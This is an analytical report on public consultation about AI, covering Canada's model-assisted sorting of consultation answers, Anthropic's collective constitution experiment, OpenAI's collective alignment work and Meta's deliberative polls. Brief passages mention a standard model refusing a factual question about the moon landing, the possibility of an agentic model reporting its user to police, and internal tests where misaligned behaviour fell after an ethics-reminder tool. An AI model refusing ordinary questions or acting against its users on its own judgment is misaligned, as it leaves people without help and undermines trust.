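2. **Splitting.** A model breaks long answers into separate points. Someone who writes that Canada should build data centres only where the local First Nation agrees may end up as one supporter of data centres and one supporter of Indigenous rights. The condition that joined the two points has gone.

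3. **Making a list of themes.** A model typically reads a sample of answers and proposes themes, which staff then merge and rename. Suppose one answer in a thousand makes a particular point, or about 65 of Canada's 64,600. A random sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing none of them (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). If so, the point gets no theme of its own unless somebody adds one later.

4. **Sorting.** The model receives each answer together with the list and picks the themes that fit. An unusual point tends to end up under the nearest familiar theme, or under "other". A proposal to give workers a veto over AI in their workplace might land under "skills and jobs", next to requests for training courses.

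5. **Summarising.** A model condenses the answers under each theme into a paragraph, and staff or another model may condense the paragraphs again. When two camps disagree, a smooth summary can list both sets of concerns as if everyone shared them.

ISED reports a success rate of at least 90% in sorting the answers, but BetaKit notes that ISED did not explain how it determined success. If the figure applies to all the answers, as many as 6,460 could be sorted incorrectly, and an average does not show which ones. If 2.5% of the answers expressed rare views, a system that sorted 92% of the common answers correctly but only 20% of the rare ones would still score 90% overall (0.975 × 0.92 + 0.025 × 0.20 ≈ 0.90). Publishing a separate error rate for each theme would reveal such a gap.

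The department knew that minority views might be overlooked. Outside researchers suggested a way to use the task force's reports to help refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions". This could help staff notice an unusual view that an expert had also expressed, but it would help less with a view that nobody on the task force held.

Human readers also miss information. At two minutes an answer, one person would need about 2,150 hours, more than a year's work, to read every answer once. A team would finish sooner, but its members would not all apply the categories in the same way. ISED says using the models saved months.

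It also calls the result "unbiased", which is harder to accept without more detail. Cohere supplied one of the four models, and its chief AI officer sat on the task force as an expert on safety and trust. The strategy that followed presents Cohere as a Canadian success. This doesn't show that the sorting favoured Cohere, but ISED could have reassured people by publishing how often the models disagreed.

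### Where the disagreements went

The summary contains almost no figures on how many respondents held each opinion. Respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract talented researchers, for example, but BetaKit could not determine who had said so or how many. Readers cannot tell whether a view came from a majority or from a few dozen well-argued answers.

In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor and colleague of Scassa's, examined how the department had treated its own experts. He gave the task force's 32 reports to two commercial AI tools and compared their summaries with ISED's. He found that the experts agreed on the importance of trust but split over regulation. Some wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow companies down and cover technology Canada does not control. The official summary presents trust as a goal on which everyone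 agrees. Geist says it also leaves out the experts' warnings that Canada was already losing influence because of its slowness.

His test has the obvious weakness of comparing one machine summary with another, but anyone can check it against the original reports, which the government published. ISED's report directs readers to a dataset of the public's answers, although Geist thought the government had not released them. Scassa credits the department with publishing the raw data promptly. She also praises it for disclosing its use of AI, since other departments have probably used AI in the same way without saying so.

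Scassa compared how the body and the conclusion of ISED's document treat regulation. She found calls in the body for "meaningful regulation", penalties for companies that break the rules, and strict liability laws, under which a company can owe damages even if it was not careless. She found little in the conclusion beyond "regulatory clarity", streamlined frameworks, certification standards, audits and education. She suspects that this consensus happened to suit the direction the government was already taking. The conclusion does drop the demand for penalties, but she overstates the case slightly, because it keeps strict liability in a sentence about security.

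Geist thinks the summary hides doubts about regulation, while Scassa thinks it plays down the demand for it. Both can be right, because Geist was examining the experts and Scassa the public. A summary that makes everyone sound moderate will misrepresent both groups if the experts are divided and the public wants firm rules.

BetaKit later tried to supply the missing numbers in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. Its staff listed words for four themes and counted how many entries contained them. Words about AI's economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about its harms in 34.6%. By theme, words about ethical harms appeared in 32% of entries, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%.

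These figures measure vocabulary. BetaKit counted the word "privacy" as a sign of concern about harm, so a complaint that privacy rules hurt small companies would count as one. The wording of the questions also affects the totals, because people tend to repeat the terms used in a question. Growth and harm came out nearly level even though the government asked far more about growth. It would be more reliable to have two people classify a random sample of the answers by hand, without seeing the machine's labels, and then compare the results. The minister's office did not comment when BetaKit asked how the government had weighted the responses.

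### The people's consultation

Some people refused to take part, so the dataset doesn't include their views. In October 2025, civil society groups and individuals published an open letter asking for a longer deadline and a more representative task force. They also objected that the survey steered people towards certain answers. The letter had 275 signatories, and its organisers set up a rival People's Consultation on AI, which ran from January to 23 March 2026.

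The People's Consultation on AI offered background reading and optional questions for people with different levels of knowledge about AI. It also gave communities a guide to holding their own small discussions. Telecommunities Canada, which promotes local community networks, combined its members' written answers with a video discussion of the same questions in its *Submission to People's Consultation on AI* (2026).

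The People's Consultation on AI drew 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Several raised concerns about job losses. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted compulsory human rights assessments for AI in the public sector, and openness about its use in immigration, policing and national security. One discussion group proposed taxing companies that benefit from AI. Parents in Vancouver objected that public debate treats the technology as inevitable, an objection that was hard to raise in a survey about how to adopt it.

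Sixty-five submissions cannot show what Canadians think, and the participants were as self-selected as those in the official consultation. Twelve of the submissions came from group discussions, so more than 65 people took part. The organisers sent everything to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March and asked for an acknowledgement. In their covering letter, which Marita (2026) forwarded to a community mailing list, they explained that these groups had stayed out of the sprint partly in protest and partly because they lacked the capacity to respond in time.

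The boycott left the organised critics out of the analysis of the 11,000 submissions, which the government could still cite. The critics' own material also arrived late. In April the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, told a reporter that the strategy was "ready to go", according to BetaKit.

### From the comments to the strategy

The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched the strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. In his introduction to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Solomon writes that the strategy reflects the voices, concerns and ambitions of the people who contributed. The document does not link any measure to a comment or group of comments, so readers have to look for links themselves by comparing it with the earlier summary.

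| What respondents asked for | What the strategy contains |
|---|---|
| Certification standards based on risk, and independent audits | A certification programme for trustworthy AI products, funding for standards, and 50 million Canadian dollars for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate models |
| Clear disclosure when a system uses AI | Work on transparency, including watermarks for AI-generated content |
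| Strict regulation of generative AI, with penalties | New privacy and online safety laws, but no general AI law |
| Strict liability | A promise to hold people accountable for online harms, but no commitment to strict liability |
| AI education for everyone | Free basic training, partly through public libraries |
| Consent and fair payment when AI uses creative work | 50 million dollars to help creators use AI "on their own terms" |
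| Less environmental damage from data centres | A plan to tie new centres to clean energy and environmental standards |

Uptake of the public's proposals appears respectable, especially on education and certification. It was lowest for the measures that would have imposed the most on companies. Respondents who wanted to be paid for their work got a programme to help them use AI instead.

The public's influence on the strategy is much harder to find. BetaKit noted in February that the summary's main points echoed what Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney had advocated before the consultation, including Canadian-controlled computing power and better access to capital. Those items would probably have been in the strategy anyway. The certification programme could have come from the public, but some task force members had also proposed trust labels and independent auditing. Nobody outside the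 government can distinguish between these explanations without internal drafts from before October 2025.

According to ISED's summary, respondents wanted a cautious approach, and many were sceptical of generative AI altogether. The strategy, however, treats low trust mainly as an obstacle to adoption and aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Safeguards may serve both caution and adoption, since people have good reason to trust a safe product. But a target of fivefold growth in business use does not seem to reflect requests to slow down.

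On 2 October 2026, after the earlier task force had finished its work, Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to give independent, practical advice, according to ISED. That month, AI by All's *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society* reported that many members came from government, universities, finance, technology and consulting, but that none were clearly designated to represent civil society. It also found no dedicated places for Indigenous peoples, workers, disabled people or young people. This is the campaign's own classification, and a professor or an official may know a good deal about any of those groups. Still, critics had made much the same complaint about the task force a year earlier.

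### An instruction written in advance

Canada's government promised to consider what people said but did not require any department to act on it. California has gone a little further. Its public engagement programme, Engaged California, addressed AI and jobs in 2026, and an executive order directs state agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable".

The instruction gives agencies a duty that contributors can cite. But like IAP2's promise to follow advice as far as possible, it leaves agencies a lot of discretion, because what is "practicable" can depend on cost, legal powers, staff time or simple inconvenience. The instruction would be stronger if agencies had to give a reason for each finding they set aside. Canada's strategy, for example, gives no reason for dropping strict liability.

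## Experiments that put public input into a model's rules

An AI developer can test public input more directly than a ministry can, by training one model on rules its staff chose and another on rules the public chose, then putting the same questions to both. Anthropic did this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about technology. In 2025 OpenAI instead asked people in 19 countries to rank a model's answers, worked out where their preferences departed from its Model Spec, and changed some of the spec's wording.

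### Asking Americans for rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that steers the model's behaviour using a written list of principles called a constitution. Staff had compiled the list from sources that included the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the 2023 experiment, ordinary Americans supplied the principles instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in enough detail to show that the researchers still had to make many choices themselves.

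A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who together resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the company's tools did not track it. They also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not skew the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That seems optimistic, because about two in five had not.

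Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on short statements on Polis, an online voting platform, and had to cast at least 30 votes before adding their own statements, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but its totals come to 38 per person and 34 per statement.

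The researchers started the vote with 21 statements because people in pilots without examples had been confused about what to propose. Seven came from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. The others covered a range of views, including that the AI should put marginalised communities first and that it should protect free speech even when the content is offensive.

The researchers then reduced the statements to 275, using criteria they had set in advance. They removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, irrelevant or too unclear to vote on, and reworded others so they could be kept. They excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution could not give the model the ability to report a crime. That was a fair technical judgement in 2023, but it kept participants from voting on a serious question, since a model that can send emails and use software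 may well be able to report its user to the police.

### How the consensus score works

The researchers wanted principles that people of different outlooks would accept, so they did not simply count votes. Polis's software first placed participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they had voted. It then sorted neighbours on the map into opinion groups, and found two. Each statement received a group-aware consensus score (GAC):

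GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over every opinion group g

P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g votes "agree" on statement s. The score runs from 0, when at least one group never agrees, to 1, when everyone in every group agrees. A "pass" lowers the score just as a "disagree" does. The invented votes below show how the score differs from a majority count, using the share of each group that agreed as the probability.

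| Invented statement | Group A | Group B | Everyone | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should name its sources | 170 of 200 agree (85%) | 43 of 50 agree (86%) | 85.2% | 0.85 × 0.86 = 0.731 |
| The AI should never swear | 190 of 200 agree (95%) | 30 of 50 agree (60%) | 88.0% | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.570 |

The statement about swearing has more supporters overall, but the smaller group supports it only weakly. The experiment's cut-off was 0.723, so the statement about sources would have entered the constitution and the one about swearing would not. If support is equal in both groups, a statement needs about 85% in each to pass (√0.723 ≈ 0.85). Even if one group is unanimous, the statement needs 72.3% support in the other, so either group has something close to a veto.

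The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, matching the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, so that training would be more likely to work without changes to the algorithm. The average statement scored 0.64 and the median 0.70, so many statements must have been close to the cut-off.

Chance would have decided some of those cases. If all the votes were on the 275 surviving statements, each statement received about 139 on average. With two equal groups of about 70 voters, the score of a statement at the cut-off would have a margin of error of roughly 0.10 either way. The cut-off also can't be reused unchanged in another country, because the score multiplies the groups' agreement rates and so falls as the number of groups grows. Five groups that each agree at 85% give a score of only 0.44.

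Huang and colleagues also measured how divisive each statement was by subtracting the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing from 1. The median was 0.25, which means a gap of 75 percentage points, and they conclude that Americans largely agree on how chatbots should behave. They concede that people may accept a general principle and still disagree about how to apply it. Most people would agree that a chatbot should be respectful, for example, but they might disagree about whether respect allows it to correct a user's religious beliefs.

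### From statements to a trained model

Participants wrote statements such as "AI should be respectful". Constitutional AI needs instructions for choosing between two answers, so the researchers changed this to "Choose the response that is most respectful". To keep an idea from counting more just because several participants had submitted it, three people independently merged overlapping statements and settled their differences by discussion.

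In training, the model writes pairs of answers to a prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. These choices train another model to score answers, and reinforcement learning pushes the original model towards answers with high scores. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its standard one. Both runs used the same data, settings, number of training steps and random seed, which is the number that determines the random choices in a run.

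This control makes the experiment unusually good evidence that changing a constitution changes a model, but it is weaker evidence about who should write one. For example, Anthropic's constitution used the word "harmless" six times, while the researchers had removed repetition from the public's, so the two differed in emphasis for a reason unrelated to public opinion. Some of the differences between the models could also be accidents of training, because there was only one model for each constitution.

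### How the two models differed

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, plain answers and access for disabled people. More than half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's more often discouraged bad behaviour.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
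| Language and general knowledge (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

An Elo score turns many head-to-head results into a rating. Paid raters in the United States talked to two models at once and chose the better answer each time. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent on harmlessness in their abstract, but in the text they report that the standard model's lead was just large enough to be statistically significant. (Their table labels the row "harmfulness", though the text treats a higher score as better.) Any loss of safety from using the public's rules was barely noticeable to raters.

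The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, including age, religion and nationality. BBQ tests for social bias by asking questions that the given information cannot settle. A typical question might mention an older and a younger man and ask which of them struggled with his phone, and an unbiased model would not guess from the stereotype. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle about disabled people may explain this. A greater willingness to leave a question open could also have helped.

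The public's model declined to give an opinion on political questions more often than the standard model did. As a result, its answers resembled those of Americans slightly less, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The Americans whose wishes it was trained on had asked for an impartial assistant, and an impartial assistant will not answer political questions the way they would. Resemblance to public opinion is therefore a poor measure of whether a developer has followed the public's instructions.

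The models also differed on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Two of the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples exaggerate how different the models would seem in ordinary use.

Nobody directly measured how well either model followed its constitution. The researchers gave every principle equal weight and left the model to resolve conflicts between them, although they expect such trade-offs to need much more human input. Participants never discussed the statements with each other. CIP nevertheless called the project a success and said it was more excited about the process than the resulting model.

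### What reached Claude

The model trained on the public's constitution was an experiment. Anthropic later added one principle from the public exercise for the Claude 3 model family, released in March 2024. The principle tells Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the other principles were the ones Anthropic had published in May 2023, according to its paper *The Claude 3 Model Family*. Anthropic credits the added principle with reducing the model's stereotype bias.

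Outsiders can trace this change unusually well because Anthropic had published its principles before the vote, the public's constitution contains the idea, and Anthropic names that constitution as the source. Concepts that the two constitutions already shared do not count as influence. Anthropic reports adding one principle for Claude 3, or about 1% of the 95 ideas. The addition matters to a blind user whose assistant now gives more usable answers, but it is a small part of what the 1,002 participants asked for.

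Anthropic published an entirely new constitution in January 2026, which explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and leaves more to the model's judgement than the old list did. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, so all other training and instructions should be consistent with it. Public input into this text would therefore matter more than input into the old list. It would also be harder to detect than a line added to a list, because an idea may survive in a long explanation without any of its original words.

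Anthropic reports in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that, while writing the constitution, it asked people from different fields and traditions for feedback on its values. Such reviewers can bring knowledge that a thousand survey participants lack, but Anthropic chose them itself.

The word "constitution" has drawn criticism. In *Examining Constitutional AI*, written for the Integrity Institute, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues consider what the term implies and recommend that Anthropic cite human rights law, including the UN's guiding principles for business. The criticism of the name is fair, because a country's constitution normally limits the people in power and they cannot rewrite it alone, while Anthropic can rewrite Claude's whenever it likes.

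### Conversations by invitation

Anthropic has interviewed large numbers of users and has also sought longer conversations with people it selected. In 2026 it described dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It wanted to learn how good character forms, and says it does not intend to align Claude with any one tradition. It says only that the conversations "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains and the behaviours it tests.

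At least one conversation led to an experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before consequential actions, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests.

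Anthropic gives no figures for the decrease, and it does not yet know whether the reminder helped or the pause alone would have had the same effect. Even so, the episode is a good example of how invited experts can contribute ideas that counting votes would not produce. It does not show that the dialogues represent anybody, since a religious scholar may see AI differently from the people who attend services. Anthropic next plans to talk to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions.

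### OpenAI's first attempts

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving grants to outside teams that were designing ways for the public to help set rules for AI, through a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. One project, Democratic Fine-Tuning, recruited 500 people to represent the US population and asked them about divisive cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who wants advice about an abortion. The organisers compiled the answers into a "moral graph" meant to identify the wisest values in the group. Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT* reports that the process helped to bridge divisions. Looking for the wisest values is different from looking for the most widely shared ones, and it requires organisers to define wisdom, which is awkward.

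OpenAI then ran its own pilot studies with about 1,000 people, who reviewed how its models behaved. It reported these in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which accompanied the February 2025 version of the rules. OpenAI cautioned that the pilots did not yet reflect broad perspectives, but said they had directly informed some of its changes.

### Ranking answers in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes the larger exercise. About 1,000 people took part, from 19 countries of residence and more than 50 countries of origin. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants could explain their choices in their native language but had to be able to read English. The study therefore includes no one who can't read English, and it offers little evidence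 of how a model should behave when it answers in Hindi or Swahili.

Participants judged sample answers without reading the Model Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts from an imaginary user, with four possible answers to each. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to reflect different opinions about the best reply, and its GPT-4o model wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, and rated a set of criteria for a good answer, to which they could add their own.

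OpenAI's participants judged concrete answers from the start, which avoided a weakness of the Anthropic experiment. Huang and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have shown people examples of a model's behaviour, so that participants could see what an abstract principle meant in practice. But OpenAI's participants did not write the rules themselves, so OpenAI had to infer a rule from a series of rankings. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Americans had proposed rules in their own words and voted on each other's proposals.

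OpenAI chose all the prompts. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later explained that the prompts covered parts of the February 2025 Spec that OpenAI considered open to different values, including fairness, empathy, uncertainty, objectivity, erotica and political manipulation. None of the sections the paper names is specifically about weapons, hacking or how far an agent may act alone, so the exercise touched on safety mainly where it overlaps with manners, opinion and taste.

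### What 80% agreement means

To compare participants' preferences with the Model Spec, which they had not read, OpenAI built a Model Spec Ranker. This reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, received the Spec and ranked the same four answers as the participants. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

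People agreed with one model's reading of the Spec, which is only indirect evidence for OpenAI's summary that they largely agreed with the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that a rule to fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" can support several rankings. It also admits that earlier training on human preferences probably affected the model that did the ranking. That model may have matched the participants because it had already learned what people tend to like, regardless of the Spec.

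The same model could rank the answers without seeing the Spec. If it still matched participants 78% of the time, the Spec would explain little of the agreement. The 78% should also be compared with chance, which would be 50% if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair. It would also help to know how often participants agreed with one another, because no single ranking can match all of them if they disagree.

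### Turning disagreements into proposals

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new wording.

In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the cases where participants and the ranker differed, and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker then ranked the answers again under the changed Spec, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI tested the procedure on large batches of conversations to find broad patterns and on single conversations to find subtle ones, and the proposals overlapped substantially.

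In the human-led version, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or did not address it. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. But one person cannot read every response once many more people take part.

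Another problem with the automated method is that it rewards any wording that makes the ranker behave more like the participants, even if they would dislike the rule when they read it. A clumsy sentence that steers GPT-5 well could beat a clear one that people would endorse. OpenAI recognises that results depend on the model used for ranking, and that a heavily automated process may lack legitimacy because people find it harder to understand.

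OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product plans and risks that the data could not show, such as mass manipulation. It separated changes of principle from clarifications, where participants wanted something OpenAI already meant the Spec to say. It also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec.

That order matters for safety because the October 2025 version of the Spec puts "root" rules at the top, where neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override them (OpenAI, 2025). These are mostly prohibitions meant to prevent catastrophic risks, physical harm and law-breaking. Defaults such as style are lower down, so the public has the best chance of changing the rules that users can already change for themselves.

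### What OpenAI changed

One change OpenAI accepted concerned political persuasion. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" under the same condition, and adds that the topic, politician or party makes no difference. These details come from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of OpenAI's announcement. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) matches it in substance, but neither source is independent of OpenAI. OwnYourAI presents this as one of the adopted changes, so there were probably others.

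OpenAI did not adopt two changes that participants supported. Many favoured more political content tailored to particular people, which the company refused because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its earlier intentions, but that it needed more research and product work to do it responsibly.

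Both requests would have loosened the rules. OpenAI was more cautious than the participants, although people who argue for public participation often expect it to restrain AI companies. This may be partly because participants judged one conversation at a time. OpenAI points out that they did not have to weigh erotica against children's safety, for example. Similarly, a campaign message written for one voter looks like a useful service, but the practice becomes dangerous when a model writes ten million of them, each aimed at a different weakness. A group that had discussed the matter with experts might have reached a different view, or kept the same one for better reasons.

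OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting these requests, unlike most of the governments in the previous section. The political change it accepted looks more like a clarification than a new principle. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the ban on targeted political manipulation among the top-level rules already in the February 2025 Spec, and the ban still applied after the change. Participants seem to have influenced how OpenAI explained the rule more than what the rule allowed.

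The revised Spec came out on 12 September 2025, 16 days after the announcement. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credits "several other improvements" to the collective alignment process without listing them. The same update reorganised the levels of authority and added rules for agents that act on a user's behalf, but OpenAI does not attribute either change to the public. It does not mention the process in its notes on the updates of October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026, which dealt with matters such as emotional reliance on chatbots and the treatment of teenagers. In explaining its approach to the Spec, OpenAI has since named collective alignment as something it is investing in.

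Two of the many limitations OpenAI lists weaken its conclusions most. The company chose the prompts, and so determined which disagreements could emerge. It also did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them. Anthropic had compared models trained on its two constitutions, but OpenAI did not compare a model trained on the old wording with one trained on the new. If one accepts the company's account, its study can show that public input led to some edits, but not that the edits changed ChatGPT's responses.

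### The follow-up round

In January 2026 Hitzig and colleagues at OpenAI released CoVal, a dataset of the criteria that participants had rated and written. After cleaning, it covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Participants had rated each criterion they saw on a scale from -10 (the model should avoid this) to +10 (the model should do this).

The full dataset includes criteria that contradict each other, while a shorter version usually keeps four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another was to include the Islamic context. The shorter version omits both but includes an instruction to mention gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the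 group.

They also used the full set of criteria to score any answer. Each criterion the answer meets adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people gave a criterion an average of 8, it adds 8 × 2 = 16 points. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 adds 10 × 1 = 10. The total is then divided by the highest possible score. The fourth root reduces the effect of the number of raters, so one person's idea still counts alongside popular ones. But participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so a good suggestion could not gather support as it could on Polis.

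To test the scores, the researchers used 140 of the prompts and recruited 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries. Participants ranked three answers to each prompt, two of them newly written. When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order.

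OpenAI presents CoVal as a tool for studying disagreement and says the criteria are not its own policy. The other 685 people in the test had taken part in the original study, so OpenAI was evidently able to reach most of its first participants again. It could also have shown them its changes to the Spec and asked whether it had understood their views.

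## Deliberative polls on AI and how discussion changed opinions

In a deliberative poll, participants discuss the issues with one another for hours, and the organisers ask them the same questions before and after. The people who voted on Anthropic's rules or ranked OpenAI's answers had no such discussion. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has held several deliberative polls on AI since 2023 under the name Community Forums, and five other companies joined it for one in 2025. Discussion changed participants' opinions on a minority of the questions. In their published statements about the results, the companies praise the exercise but name no product or policy that it changed.

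### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s. Organisers have used the method in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, and it contributed to constitutional changes in Mongolia, according to Democracy Technologies, an online magazine that observed Meta's forum on generative AI in October 2023. The most detailed account of that forum is *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024), by Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, who work at the Stanford laboratories that ran the event.

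Meta's forum recruited from the polling company YouGov's panels of people who have signed up to take surveys, whereas a textbook deliberative poll starts with a random sample of the population. YouGov surveyed about 16,300 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a third said they would be interested in a series of online discussions. The organisers invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 took part, fewer than one in ten of those surveyed.

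YouGov then weighted the answers by traits such as age, gender and education. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results hold for each country's general population. That goes too far, because weighting cannot correct for participants' interest in AI. Before the forum, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Seven months earlier, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, according to the figure Huang and colleagues cited for their experiment with Anthropic.

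In the first survey, participants rated proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support) and answered factual questions about AI. They then received a 50-page information pack, with a video version to follow. The pack explained how chatbots work and gave arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. Meta's partner, the Behavioural Insights Team, wrote educational materials for the forum. The team is a consultancy that applies research on human behaviour. An advisory committee checked the briefing.

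The participants met online in groups of 8 to 12, in Portuguese, German, Spanish or English, for two sessions of about three hours. Stanford's software moderated the discussions instead of a human. It introduced each topic, kept a queue of speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted people who had not spoken and flagged offensive language. Democracy Technologies observed that many speakers didn't realise they could give up the rest of their turn, so the groups sat in silence until the time ran out. It also saw some participants keep their cameras off and say nothing, however often the software prompted them.

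Near the end of each discussion, the groups wrote questions for experts and voted on which to ask. A panel of six specialists answered them in a joint session. Afterwards the participants filled in the survey again.

Opinions can also change over a few weeks for reasons unrelated to the forum, such as a news story about chatbots. The organisers therefore used a control group of 1,502 other people who had expressed interest but were asked only to fill in the two surveys. This was a good choice, since these people probably resemble the participants more than the average citizen does. But 74% of the control group completed the second survey, while only 39% of the people invited to the weekend forum attended, so those who did may have been unusually open to changing their minds.

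### What the 2023 discussions changed

To estimate the effect of the forum, Chang and colleagues subtracted the change in the control group from the change among participants:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

American participants, for example, lowered their rating of letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user from 5.11 to 4.15. The control group, which held no discussion, also lowered its rating, from 5.14 to 4.77, so the forum accounts for about 0.60 of a point. More than a third of the participants' fall would probably have happened anyway, but without a control group the organisers would have attributed all of it to the forum.

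The largest effect in each country was as follows, in points on the 0–10 scale.

| Country | Proposal | Participants | Control group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations without telling the user | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| United States | Use past conversations without telling the user | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| Spain | Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
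| Germany | Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |

The German result is weaker than it looks. More than half of it comes from a fall in the control group, which had not discussed anything. The two German groups were also a poor match, because before the forum they already differed on 13 of the 36 proposals compared, including this one. In each of the other three countries, the two groups differed on at most three proposals.

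Chang and colleagues made 144 comparisons across the four countries and found a statistically significant effect in 30: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. If the forum had changed nothing, about 7 would have been significant at the 5% level by chance (144 × 0.05). Discussion therefore had real effects, but on most proposals any change in participants' ratings beyond the control group's was too small to detect. Chang and colleagues reasonably point out that it is also useful to know which opinions people keep after hearing the arguments against them.

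After the discussions, support for having chatbots draw on international organisations, even where these conflict with local views, rose among participants in Spain and fell among those in Brazil. If the briefing was slanted, it did not move both countries in the same direction on this question.

Some of the shifts look larger as percentages. The share of Spaniards who wanted chatbots to seem human rose from 37.7% to 53.7%. Support for reminding users with every answer that they are talking to a machine fell from 33.6% to 19% in the United States and from 21.6% to 6% in Spain. Participants still wanted to know that they were talking to a machine, but they came to prefer occasional reminders, apparently because many had decided that constant ones would be a nuisance.

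However, percentages can mislead because many people who answer "don't know" in the first survey have an opinion by the second. The numbers of supporters and opponents can then both grow while the average barely moves. Groups also remained divided after discussion. About 60% of German men and 35% of German women thought chatbots should be able to give offensive answers in some circumstances, and the forum hardly narrowed the gap.

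### Warmer feelings towards AI

In every country, more participants said AI has a positive impact after the discussions than before. The figures below come from a report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) on the forums from 2023 to 2025.

| Year | Country | Positive before | Positive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
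| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
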